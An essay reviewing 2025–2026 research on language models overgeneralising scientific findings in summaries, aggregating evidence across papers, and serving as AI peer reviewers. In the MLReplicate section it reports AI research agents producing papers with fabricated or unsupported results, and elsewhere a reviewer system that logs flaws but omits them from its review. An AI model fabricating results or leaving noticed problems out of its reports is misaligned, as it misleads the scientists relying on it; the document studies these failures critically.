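A model can correctly judge that a trial favours a drug and still describe the result too broadly. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure over 12 weeks in men under 50. The summary "the drug lowers blood pressure" gets the direction right but also covers women, older men and long-term use. A reader may be as confident in this broader claim as the trial justifies being in the narrow one. The problem gets worse when a model combines many such summaries, because the missing details often explain why studies differ.

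### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most summarised one of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles.

A conclusion counted as broad if it had any of three features. It could describe a whole category without saying how many members or which ones, as in "statins reduce heart attacks" (linguists call such sentences generics). It could be in the present tense, which suggests that the result holds beyond the people studied. Or it could recommend an action. A summary overgeneralised if its conclusion was broad and the original's wasn't.

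For example, according to one abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe option for improving blood sugar in these patients. It omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added the claim that the drug is safe.

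The table shows how often the newer models in the study drew a broad conclusion from 100 medical abstracts, under three different prompts.

| Text | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
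| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the abstracts' 20% from these figures, which gives overgeneralisation rates of 26% to 73% for the three worst models. The subtraction understates the problem, because an abstract whose conclusion is already broad can't become broader under their definition. When told to avoid inaccuracies, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of the 80 abstracts whose conclusions weren't already broad.

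Across the study, that instruction raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they didn't test this explanation. The instruction didn't mention scope, which may explain why it failed to help, but not why it made broad conclusions more likely.

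They recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That is a weak reason to recommend Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the share of broad conclusions. Its rate of 40% is almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41%, which they counted as significant. The case is better for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for the older Claude 2, which had a rate of 19%.

Experts had also written summaries of the 100 full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of the experts' summaries were broad, for instance, about 68% of the models' would be, which is a little over twice as often, not nearly five times. The figure also averages very different models. The odds ratio was about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29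 for DeepSeek. This comparison didn't include Claude.

### What newer models do

These rates come from older models, the newest of the ten dating from early 2025. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch describes a small retest of the same three prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the same kinds of generalisation didn't reliably appear. Grawitch calls the test anecdotal, and it used only one article (Peters and Chin-Yee's own), so it can't give a new rate. But it is a reason not to quote the old rates as if they described current models.

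*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small recent models make findings sound more certain than the source does. A summary can do this by dropping "may", which is a related but different fault from widening a finding's scope by dropping a phrase such as "in men under 50". When five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers, they changed how certain the finding sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Across the rewriting tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

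The changes were more common when the models wrote in a newspaper style. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 75% of the sentences, partly by using stronger verbs such as "discovered". The changes could also build up with repeated paraphrasing. When Haiku paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version sounded more certain. It agreed with the average human rating more closely than a typical person did, but people agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact rates are uncertain.

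The two studies differ on whether it helps to lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, and they recommend this for important work. Belem and colleagues found that models inflated certainty more when they always chose the most likely word, which is what a temperature of zero does. Both results may be right, since the studies measured different faults in different models, but users can't assume that a low temperature is safer.

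Larger models also still write worse summaries than good human writers. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had people rank human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five sets of documents, only some of them scientific. People ranked the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. They rated the human summaries more faithful and informative, but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The models' factual errors were a particular problem in claims that required reasoning or synthesis.

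*Faithful by Design* (2026) found that models summarising clinical trials mostly reported the statistics correctly but added claims that weren't in the trial record. On a scale from 1 to 3, the summaries averaged 2.73 for statistics and 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, though only one person rated them.

Some evidence points the other way. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared experts with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 at summarising a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation, and found no significant differences. But a consensus statement already consists of general recommendations, so a summary can't broaden it as much as it could broaden the findings of a single trial.

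### How broadly models read general statements

Models may write broad summaries partly because they read general statements more broadly than scientists do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, gave 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine to 432 people and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, each run 50 times. Each finding appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each finding applied, from only the people studied to all people, and how credible it was, both on five-point scales.

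The table shows how each group's ratings of the generics differed from those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely the finding applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople interpret the findings more broadly than experts in the relevant fields do, and both models' interpretations are broader still. The gap between biomedical researchers and DeepSeek is one point on a five-point scale.

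Peters and colleagues also asked people and models how best to report that a treatment had a significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second wording in 52% of its runs, once with the explanation that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek chose it in only 4%, even though it interpreted generics more broadly than ChatGPT-5 did. A model's interpretation of generics therefore doesn't fully explain which wording it chooses.

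The models' broad readings may be right. Some of the findings were well established, such as that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, and DeepSeek often cited other research to justify its ratings. The participants saw no details of the studies, so the survey shows that models and experts read the sentences differently, but it doesn't show which reading was right.

The survey also casts doubt on Peters and Chin-Yee's proposed remedy of making models summarise results in the past tense. Laypeople read past-tense findings much more broadly than the experts did. Switching to the past tense lowered the models' ratings even less than laypeople's, if at all.

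### When a summary may simplify

Grawitch mainly objects that Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from a text's wording, not from what its evidence supports. Readers expect a summary to interpret a study, and scientists themselves generalise freely in the discussion sections of their papers. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad conclusions are justified and didn't try to judge which. But they argue that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get that text's claims.

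The objection is strongest for changes of tense. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase these heartbeats. This change counts as an overgeneralisation, as the dulaglutide summary does, but is unlikely to mislead many readers.

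Grawitch is less convincing in treating abstracts as an unusually cautious standard. If an abstract overstates its result, a faithful summary will too. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion, though the study used only one model and one publisher's journals. Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine learning abstracts after language models came into wide use.

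A better standard is that of *RIGOURATE* (2026), which counts a claim as overstated when its wording goes beyond what the paper's methods and results support. By that standard, the coffee summary is probably acceptable, but the dulaglutide one is doubtful because 26 weeks of data provide little evidence about years of treatment. Added context can also be acceptable. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that human summaries of science papers scored below the models' average when every claim had to come from the source, but their scores recovered when checkers could also use outside knowledge.

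A summary can reasonably leave out a detail if restoring it wouldn't change what the reader believes or does. Fewer details meet this test when the summary is about a theoretical claim, because the step from a narrow result to a general claim is usually the part in dispute. If the summary gives only the general claim, readers can't judge whether that step is justified.

### Combining evidence from many papers

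A summary that leaves out a study's dose or population also leaves out details a model would need to explain an apparent conflict with another study.

Ai and colleagues built ProClaim-eval, a set of 718 consensus claims from molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics, to test how well systems combine evidence. One typical claim is the false statement that the protein CSK directly activates the protein SRC. For each claim, a system has to search the literature and answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain".

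The answer "Uncertain" is meant for evidence that only partly supports a claim, or for equally credible sources that disagree. But it is never the correct answer in the benchmark, so a system that answers "Uncertain" because it finds the literature split gets no credit. Ai and colleagues also filtered out many contested claims. They kept a gene regulation claim only if all its expert-reviewed sentences agreed, and they left out confirmed planets flagged as controversial from the astronomy claims. These choices make the benchmark's answers more trustworthy, but they also prevent it from measuring how well a system handles real disagreement.

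In their own system, ProClaim, a small model reads each paper the search returns, extracts one-sentence facts and labels each as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. ProClaim saves the labelled facts in a file outside the main model's prompt and uses them to choose what to search for next.

Ai and colleagues tested whether the stored facts help by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same retrieved papers in different forms for 200 claims. Its verdicts matched the consensus 65% of the time with abstracts, 70% with full texts where available, and 77% with the extracted facts. Because the papers were the same, better searching can't explain the difference. But the facts came with labels, so another model had already done part of the judging, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the labels and how much from the shorter text.

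The extraction step can also lose the conditions under which a result holds. Its instructions require a statement, its stance, its source and a confidence score, but not the population, dose or other conditions. The instructions' example of a good fact is a general statement in the present tense, that one protein directly stimulates the activity of another. Leaving out conditions does little harm on ProClaim-eval, where most of the claims are equally general, but it could do a lot of harm with a theory that holds only under some conditions. A list of facts also doesn't show which papers share a flaw, so a model may count correlated evidence as if it were independent.

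ProClaim must also decide when it has enough evidence. A small trained classifier did this better than stopping after a fixed number of search rounds, with 77% agreement against 65%. However, deciding at random reached about 70%, so only part of the gain comes from judging the evidence. The classifier was also trained to treat evenly divided evidence as insufficient, so it will tend to keep the system searching when a literature really is split, even though the right conclusion may be that the evidence is divided.

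Across all 718 claims, ProClaim agreed with the consensus 73% of the time, compared with 68% for both Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents with the same search tools. On many of the claims, ProClaim also processed several times as much text as they did. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, so newer models might do better with or without a store.

### Comparisons with expert reviews

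OpenScholar, a system that searches for papers and revises its answers using its own feedback, appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Experts in four fields preferred its literature reviews to those of PhD students and postdocs, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), and each review cost less than a penny.

A preference for one review over another doesn't show that the preferred review's conclusions follow from the studies it cites. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues warn that a single overall judgement can favour fluent writing even when a summary leaves out important information. Checking each citation would help, but a review can cite every study accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from the studies as a group.

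OpenScholar did poorly on ProClaim-eval, mainly because it often declined to answer. On one set of claims about proteins, it answered "uncertain" 58% of the time, but about 86% of its other answers were correct. Ai and colleagues had to rephrase the claims as questions to suit the system, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of its reviews, though it suggests that OpenScholar is more cautious than careless.

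Comparisons with systematic reviews test conclusions more directly. In one by Polzak and colleagues, the best model disagreed with the reviewers more than a third of the time, even when it was given the relevant trials. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* describes a case in which GPT-5 was asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms. The expected answer was "no evidence". GPT-5 answered "yes", even though it wrote that there were no randomised trials and that all the data were observational.

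In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, models were accurate at extracting data and finding errors. But they correctly predicted an update to a lymphoma guideline before its publication only 36.7% to 40% of the time, even though the trial data were already public. Guideline writers also consider practical matters such as cost, so a wrong prediction doesn't always mean that a model misjudged the evidence.

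### Where the errors arise

A system that reviews literature can fail at three stages. It can miss an important paper (retrieval), misjudge what a paper found (reading), or draw the wrong conclusion from findings it has read correctly (aggregation). An overall score doesn't show which stage failed. If a system needs all three stages and the errors are independent, succeeding 90% of the time at retrieval, 90% at reading and 80% at aggregation gives an overall success rate of about 65%. A system that reads and combines papers perfectly but finds the right ones only 65% of the time would get the same score.

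To separate the stages, researchers have to control what the model receives.

| Test | What the model receives | Errors that lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Windisch | One trial's abstract | Reading |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | One abstract or article | Reading or restating |
| Polzak and colleagues | The trials behind a review | Reading or aggregation |
| Ai and colleagues, same papers in different forms | Papers that ProClaim found | Retrieval, reading or aggregation, but retrieval is the same for each form |
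| Ai and colleagues, complete systems | Search tools | Retrieval, reading or aggregation |

Testing each stage separately can also show that different set-ups suit different stages. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* compares GPT-5 with human reviewers at nine stages of a review. GPT-5's automatic mode was good at writing inclusion criteria but excluded too many articles. Its agent mode was better at appraising and summarising studies.

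Retrieval errors are easy to mistake for errors of judgement. When Ai and colleagues used the full sentence of each nuclear physics claim as the search query, they found no papers for 83 of the 85 claims. They switched to shorter queries, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, given up to five search results, still matched the consensus on only 13% of the claims. It answered "uncertain" for another 32%, so it gave the wrong verdict on more than half. Since 77 of the 85 claims are true, most of its errors must have been refutations of true claims. The "refute" label also covers a lack of support, so a model that fails to detect a poor search can refute a claim simply because the search missed the relevant papers.

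Models rarely misread an abstract that states its result plainly, as Windisch's experiments showed, but they seem to have more trouble combining evidence. Kosmos was much less accurate when it interpreted literature and data together than when it reported either alone. GPT-5's answer about shoulder surgery is a clearer example of this difficulty, because its explanation described the evidence correctly.

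Researchers could measure aggregation separately by giving a model findings that experts had extracted, with their conditions included, and asking what follows from them. ProClaim's extracted facts come close to this, but a small model wrote them, so errors in the final verdict may have come from the extraction.

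## Whether AI reviewers notice conclusions the results do not support

Authors also combine evidence when they draw a conclusion from several results in one paper, and a peer reviewer has to check that the results support it. AI reviewers, which use language models to write critical reviews of papers, now do some of this checking. This is harder than comparing one claim with one table, because nobody tells the reviewer which claim to doubt.

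### Breaking one link in a sound paper

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) describes a sound empirical paper as a hierarchy with four levels. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, which is the contribution the authors announce. A finding is sound only if all its conclusions are sound and jointly support it. Likewise, a conclusion is sound only if all its results are sound and jointly support it. Judging the method takes knowledge of the field, but a careful reader can mostly check the other links using only the paper.

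A finding is unsound if even one step in its argument fails. In one of their examples, a paper reports that a speech model called Spoken-LLM outperforms text-only baselines and earlier speech models. The edited version says it outperforms "all existing models". The experiments are the same in both versions. They make the broader claim slightly more probable but don't establish it, because they compared Spoken-LLM with only some of the existing models. Language models often widen claims like this when they summarise papers. This section is about whether they notice when an author does it.

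Dycke and Gurevych had GPT-4o-mini edit 133 papers that AI conferences had accepted. It produced 391 versions in which the results no longer supported the conclusions. In some, it changed the finding by presenting a correlation as a cause, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a condition. In others, it added an unsupported result to a conclusion or weakened a result that a conclusion depended on, such as by lowering a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. Another 540 versions had harmless changes to spelling, grammar, layout, or the use of active and passive voice.

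Twelve AI reviewers then reviewed the original and edited papers. A reviewer that notices broken links should, on average, write more about soundness, make fewer positive comments and give a lower score. None changed its reviews significantly more for broken links than for harmless edits on any of these measures. To check that the measures work, Dycke and Gurevych simulated an ideal reviewer by taking an existing review, adding a comment about the flaw and lowering the score. The simulated reviews changed significantly on all three measures.

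They conclude that the systems "clearly lack this skill", which is a little stronger than the experiment shows. The simulated reviewer already knew about the flaw, so it can't stand in for a human reviewer. It also paraphrased one review each time, while the real systems wrote every review from scratch. When a paper was edited harmlessly, only 27% to 57% of the points in the systems' reviews of the two versions appeared in both. With that much random variation, one new sentence about an overstated claim could easily go undetected. People who checked a sample of the edits meant to introduce flaws judged that 90% made the paper less sound, but they agreed only weakly on which ones. The result is still worrying, because an editor who read only the tone and score of the reviews would have had no warning of the flaws.

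### Asking whether the review mentions the flaw

A more direct test is to check whether each review points out the planted error. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) did this in *ProReviewer* with 115 of the same papers, each in three versions that contained different kinds of error. Their own system, also called ProReviewer, keeps a log as it reads. It records each of the paper's claims as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, and updates the entry when it finds new evidence. It must then cite log entries for every strength and weakness in its review.

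ProReviewer mentioned 27% of the errors, and the best prompted system, AI-Scientist-v2, mentioned 21%. ProReviewer ran on a model with eight billion parameters and AI-Scientist-v2 on one about 50 times as large, so the log and the training evidently help. Nearly all of the advantage came from altered findings, such as a claim widened to all models. ProReviewer mentioned 24% of these and AI-Scientist-v2 mentioned 9%. Both mentioned 27% of the unsupported conclusions.

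Fang and colleagues also looked at 150 errors that ProReviewer missed. In about half of the missed altered results, the system had accepted a statement in the text without checking it against the table. Claims that reversed cause and effect were among the hardest errors to catch, because "A causes B" and "B causes A" can sound equally plausible.

ProReviewer often noticed unsupported conclusions but left them out of its review. In 44% of the sampled misses, it had recorded the inconsistency in its log but reported other complaints instead, such as missing baselines. If that sample is typical, ProReviewer noticed about 59% of these errors (the 27% it reported, plus 44% of the remaining 73%). Some models similarly list conflicting evidence and then give a one-sided verdict. Reporting every doubt in the log would include the omitted errors, but it would also add weaker complaints.

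The log can be wrong too. Two people checked 172 of the entries that the reviews cited and found 87% faithful to the paper. Some of the unfaithful entries took a number from the wrong row of a table. Others attributed an explanation to the authors that the paper never gives, so the system sometimes adds unsupported interpretations of its own.

### Stronger models catch more

Newer and larger models do much better. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. A system got credit only if it quoted the altered passage and explained what was wrong with it. The table shows results on the 24 papers used to test the most expensive models. OpenAIReview is an open system that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. Reviewer3 is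 a commercial product.

| Kind of error | GPT-5.5, one prompt | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% | 35.4% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% | 28.1% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Small change to the mathematics | 45.8% | 47.3% | 18.8% |
| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% | 26.5% |

The first two rows matter most because they include misinterpreted results, reversed causes and claims that the evidence doesn't support. GPT-5.5 caught two thirds of these errors with a single prompt and about five sixths with OpenAIReview. So the finding that AI reviewers don't react to broken reasoning applies to systems from 2024 and 2025, but no longer to the best ones.

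The choice of model explains much of the difference. With the same software, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, caught only 33% of the errors. But the tests also differ. Nguyen and colleagues filtered out edits that could pass for typos, which probably made the remaining errors easier to notice than a score changed from 0.907 to 0.807. OpenAIReview also makes about 19 comments on a paper, so it has many chances to mention the right error. Reviewer3 reports only a few high-priority problems, which partly explains its low score.

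A language model wrote the planted errors, and they may be the kinds that other models find easy to spot. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of them by hand and judged 33 to be definite errors. Testing whether models miss the errors that human authors make is harder, because nobody has a complete list of those errors.

Their benchmark also doesn't count false alarms. The best evidence on those comes from a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and made 27,587 comments. Users voted on only 690 of them, 407 in favour and 283 against. An AI judge attributed 39% of the negative votes to comments about problems that didn't exist, 17% to trivial complaints, and 22% to correct comments that the author had apparently dismissed. People who vote are unlikely to be typical, so these figures are better evidence of the kinds of bad comment than of how common they are.

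### Scientists judge the criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problems a reviewer raises are real and important, rather than whether the reviewer finds a planted error. They collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with their original human reviews, and had three AI reviewers read the papers as first submitted. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms on whether each was correct, how significant it was on a scale from 0 to 2, and whether it came with enough evidence.

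| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

A criticism met all three standards if it was correct, received the top mark for significance and had enough evidence. GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer of each paper on this combined measure (p = 0.009), even though its criticisms were wrong more often. The other two models were about level with the best human.

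However, the measure favours short reviews. The AI reviewers could raise at most five points, so they had a reason to choose their strongest ones, while the human reviewers averaged nearly nine and often included small corrections that authors would want. The limit probably raised the AI reviewers' percentages, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for them. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to the top-rated humans' criticisms and 259 times to GPT-5.2's. An author would therefore have received about twice as many good criticisms from the best human reviewer, along with more weak ones. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human's in 48.6% of cases.

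### The same five points from every model

AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms much more often than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted a pair as a match if both were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% of those from two people. The same complaint from three AI reviewers is therefore weaker confirmation than the same complaint from three people, because the AI reviewers may agree only because they share a flaw.

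A single AI reviewer still finds problems that a human panel misses. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. Three AI reviewers together commented on most of the same parts of the paper as the human reviewers, but they raised only 46% of the criticisms that a human reviewer made.

The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist who rated this objection explained that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to publish it. The objection wasn't a useful criticism of that paper, though an outsider may think GPT-5.2 had a point about how physics ought to work.

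Other mistakes were plain misreadings. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes that correction over several lines and gives an equation for it. Kim and colleagues blame the way AI agents shorten what they have read when they run out of space, which can lose such details. A claim that something is missing is worth checking before anyone acts on it.

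The AI reviewers' strengths were mostly in laborious checks. They found doubtful statistical assumptions and inconsistencies between sections, and they read the authors' code. In one paper on simulating electrons, GPT-5.2 noticed that the main text, the written algorithm and the code didn't clearly describe the same calculation. The scientist who rated this was impressed, because checking the code takes too long to do regularly.

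### A good review can miss the main flaw

GPT-5.2 outscored the best human reviewers, while other AI reviewers missed most planted errors. These results differ partly because the weakest systems in the planted-error tests were older or much smaller. But a single model could produce both results, because raising good criticisms and catching a particular broken inference are different tasks.

Suppose a paper has 20 real weaknesses, one of which is that its main conclusion goes beyond its results. A reviewer that picks five of the 20 at random has 100% precision but only 25% recall, so on average it mentions the unsupported conclusion in one review out of four. Choosing the most important weaknesses first should help, but ProReviewer's log shows that a system can notice a serious flaw and then write about something else.

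PeerReview Bench, which Kim and colleagues built from 78 of the papers, measures both. Precision is the share of a system's criticisms that an AI judge rates as meeting all three standards, and recall is the share of the good human criticisms that the system also makes. GPT-5.4 scored 93.8% on precision and 26.6% on recall, very close to the invented example. When it could make up to 15 criticisms instead of five, its recall rose to 42.3% and its precision didn't fall, so it had missed some of the human criticisms because of the limit.

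The precision figures look too high. The AI judge passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists had passed 60.0%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were close, at 53.4% and 50.2%. The judge therefore seems to be lenient towards some models and not others, which makes it risky to use for choosing between them.

Human reviewers also miss a lot. One human reviewer made only about 26% of the criticisms that another made of the same paper, and a single AI reviewer made 27%. The planted-error tests covered only AI systems, so they don't show what share of the errors a typical human reviewer would have found.

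### Training a reviewer to be right

The third view in this debate, that training can teach models to weigh evidence, has some support here. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to judge only soundness, not novelty or clarity. They collected about 23,000 criticisms that people and GPT-5.2 had written about 989 conference papers. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each criticism rested on correct premises and whether it cast real doubt on a main claim or its central evidence. By this standard, only 27% of the criticisms were good, and 45% relied on premises that were wrong or uncertain.

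The training rewards a model for its F1, which combines precision and recall. The trained model, with four billion parameters, reached an F1 of 45.1, while Claude Opus 5 reached 39.1. Opus found 73.8% of the known serious problems (recall), but only 29.3% of its criticisms were good (precision), and the rest were mistaken or didn't matter much. The small model found 51.4% of the problems, and 47.4% of its criticisms were good.

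Ryu and colleagues showed why both measures are needed by removing parts of the reward. Without the part for recall, precision rose to 65.0% but the model found only 10.3% of the known problems. Without the part that checks premises, precision fell to 13.1%. A developer who trained a reviewer only to cover what earlier reviewers had said could get one whose criticisms are mostly unfounded.

Some of the trained model's advantage over Opus 5 may come from learning what GPT-5.4 scores highly, since GPT-5.4 graded the test and a model trained to imitate it supplied part of the reward. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, the trained model still led by 44.4 to 33.1. Changing the grader also lowered Opus's recall from 73.8% to 54.2%, even though the papers and reviews were presumably the same, so neither figure precisely measures what Opus found. Experts compared the trained model's reviews of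 seven papers with those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another strong model, and preferred the trained model's for five.

The skill also carried over to new fields. On a version of PeerReview Bench, training on AI papers raised the small model's F1 from 22.7 to 58.7. This is more encouraging than the biology experiments, in which training didn't help a model separate true hypotheses from false ones in a new area. But a reviewer can find many problems by comparing parts of one paper, which works similarly in every field, whereas predicting a gene's activity takes specific knowledge of the gene.

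### When the text is consistent but the results are not real

A reviewer who reads only the paper can't detect results that the authors, or an AI agent, made up if those results are consistent with each other. In *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), six AI research systems, mostly running on models from 2024 and early 2025, tried to produce papers on the topics of eight prize-winning machine learning papers. They produced 45 manuscripts, 37 of which were long enough to review. Three AI reviewers used by a conference for AI scientists assessed these, and 10 were accepted.

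Three human researchers then reviewed each of the 10 papers and generally recommended rejection. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The abstract describes the 59% as a share of the acceptances, but that can't be right, since 59% of 10 isn't a whole number. The figure corresponds to about 18 of the 30 human reviews.

The comparison has gaps. People didn't review the 27 rejected papers, so we don't know whether the AI reviewers at least removed the worst ones. The human reviewers knew that AI had written everything they read, which may have made them more suspicious. And as *RECLAIM* (2026) points out, nobody validated the experiments behind the accepted papers, so the reviewers may have missed fabrications too. The AI and human soundness ratings of the 10 papers correlated fairly closely (0.77), which suggests that the AI reviewers could rank the papers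 but were too lenient, though ten papers are too few to be sure.

One remedy is to run the authors' code. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) splits a paper into claims and checks them against the literature, the derivations, the experimental design and the code. An experiment that can run counts as evidence only if it uses the same data, measure and model as the claim. FactReview then labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

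One paper described software that generates textures for a city scene from a written instruction. FactReview ran the software on one scene, first with the instruction "university campus" and then with "industrial district". Both times, the software passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the textures, so the instruction had no effect on the textures. The paper also credited most of its image quality to one component, but its own table showed that removing a different component reduced image quality more than three times as much. Running the code exposed the first problem, while the second is an unsupported conclusion that a reader could find in the table.

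Across 300 papers, FactReview mislabelled 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported. The agent Codex, with the same instructions and budget, mislabelled 15.3%, and a single request to a model mislabelled 29.6%. FactReview also confirmed fewer of the good claims than Codex did, 77.6% compared with 81.7%. The reference answers may slightly favour FactReview, because the people who wrote them started from claims its software had extracted, although they added the ones it had missed.

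Running code contributed less than the system's description suggests. Only 28 of the 300 papers had code to run. At least one experiment finished for 14 of these, and only eight yielded valid evidence about a claim. Without this step, false support on the 28 papers would have risen from 6.5% to 8.0%. Removing the check of experimental design raised false support more, from 6.8% to 12.7% across all 300 papers.

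The final step, reaching a verdict, mattered almost as much. FactReview has a language model judge whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, then applies fixed rules to those judgments. When Yue and colleagues gave the model the same evidence and rules but let it decide the verdict itself, false support rose to 12.4%. Models seem to be more reliable at judging separate pieces of evidence than at applying a strict standard to all of them together. Fixed rules help with the second task, at least when the claim is narrow enough for the rules to make sense.

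### What a reviewer can hand over

The case for delegating to AI is strongest for finding possible problems, provided that a person checks them. Yue and colleagues had ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience assess 36 papers. Working alone, the students found an average of 5.6 of the known problems in 96 minutes. With a FactReview report they found 9.4 in 25 minutes, and with a Codex report 7.1 in 34 minutes. These times exclude the wait for the report, and more experienced reviewers might gain less. But the gain is large, and a false alarm wastes only the time needed to dismiss it.

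People can also have models do checks that they rarely have time for themselves, such as comparing the code with the text or the abstract with the tables. Using more than one model makes sense here, because in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, the best single model caught 71.6% of the planted errors and six models together caught 83.3%. Authors can run these checks before they submit, when a mistaken criticism won't hurt their chances of acceptance.

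It is much riskier to treat a review with no serious complaints as proof that a paper's conclusions are sound. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a paper's main conclusion goes beyond its results. If a reviewer that catches 83% of such errors doesn't object to the conclusion, the chance falls to about 7%. If the reviewer catches only 27%, the chance falls to about 24%, so the lack of an objection is very weak evidence that the conclusion is sound. These figures assume that the reviewer never objects to a sound conclusion. If it sometimes does, the lack of an objection is even weaker evidence.

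An editor will usually not know which of these detection rates applies. The rates vary greatly between systems, and the tests used errors that models wrote. If authors run the editor's AI reviewer before submitting and fix what it finds, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones it misses.

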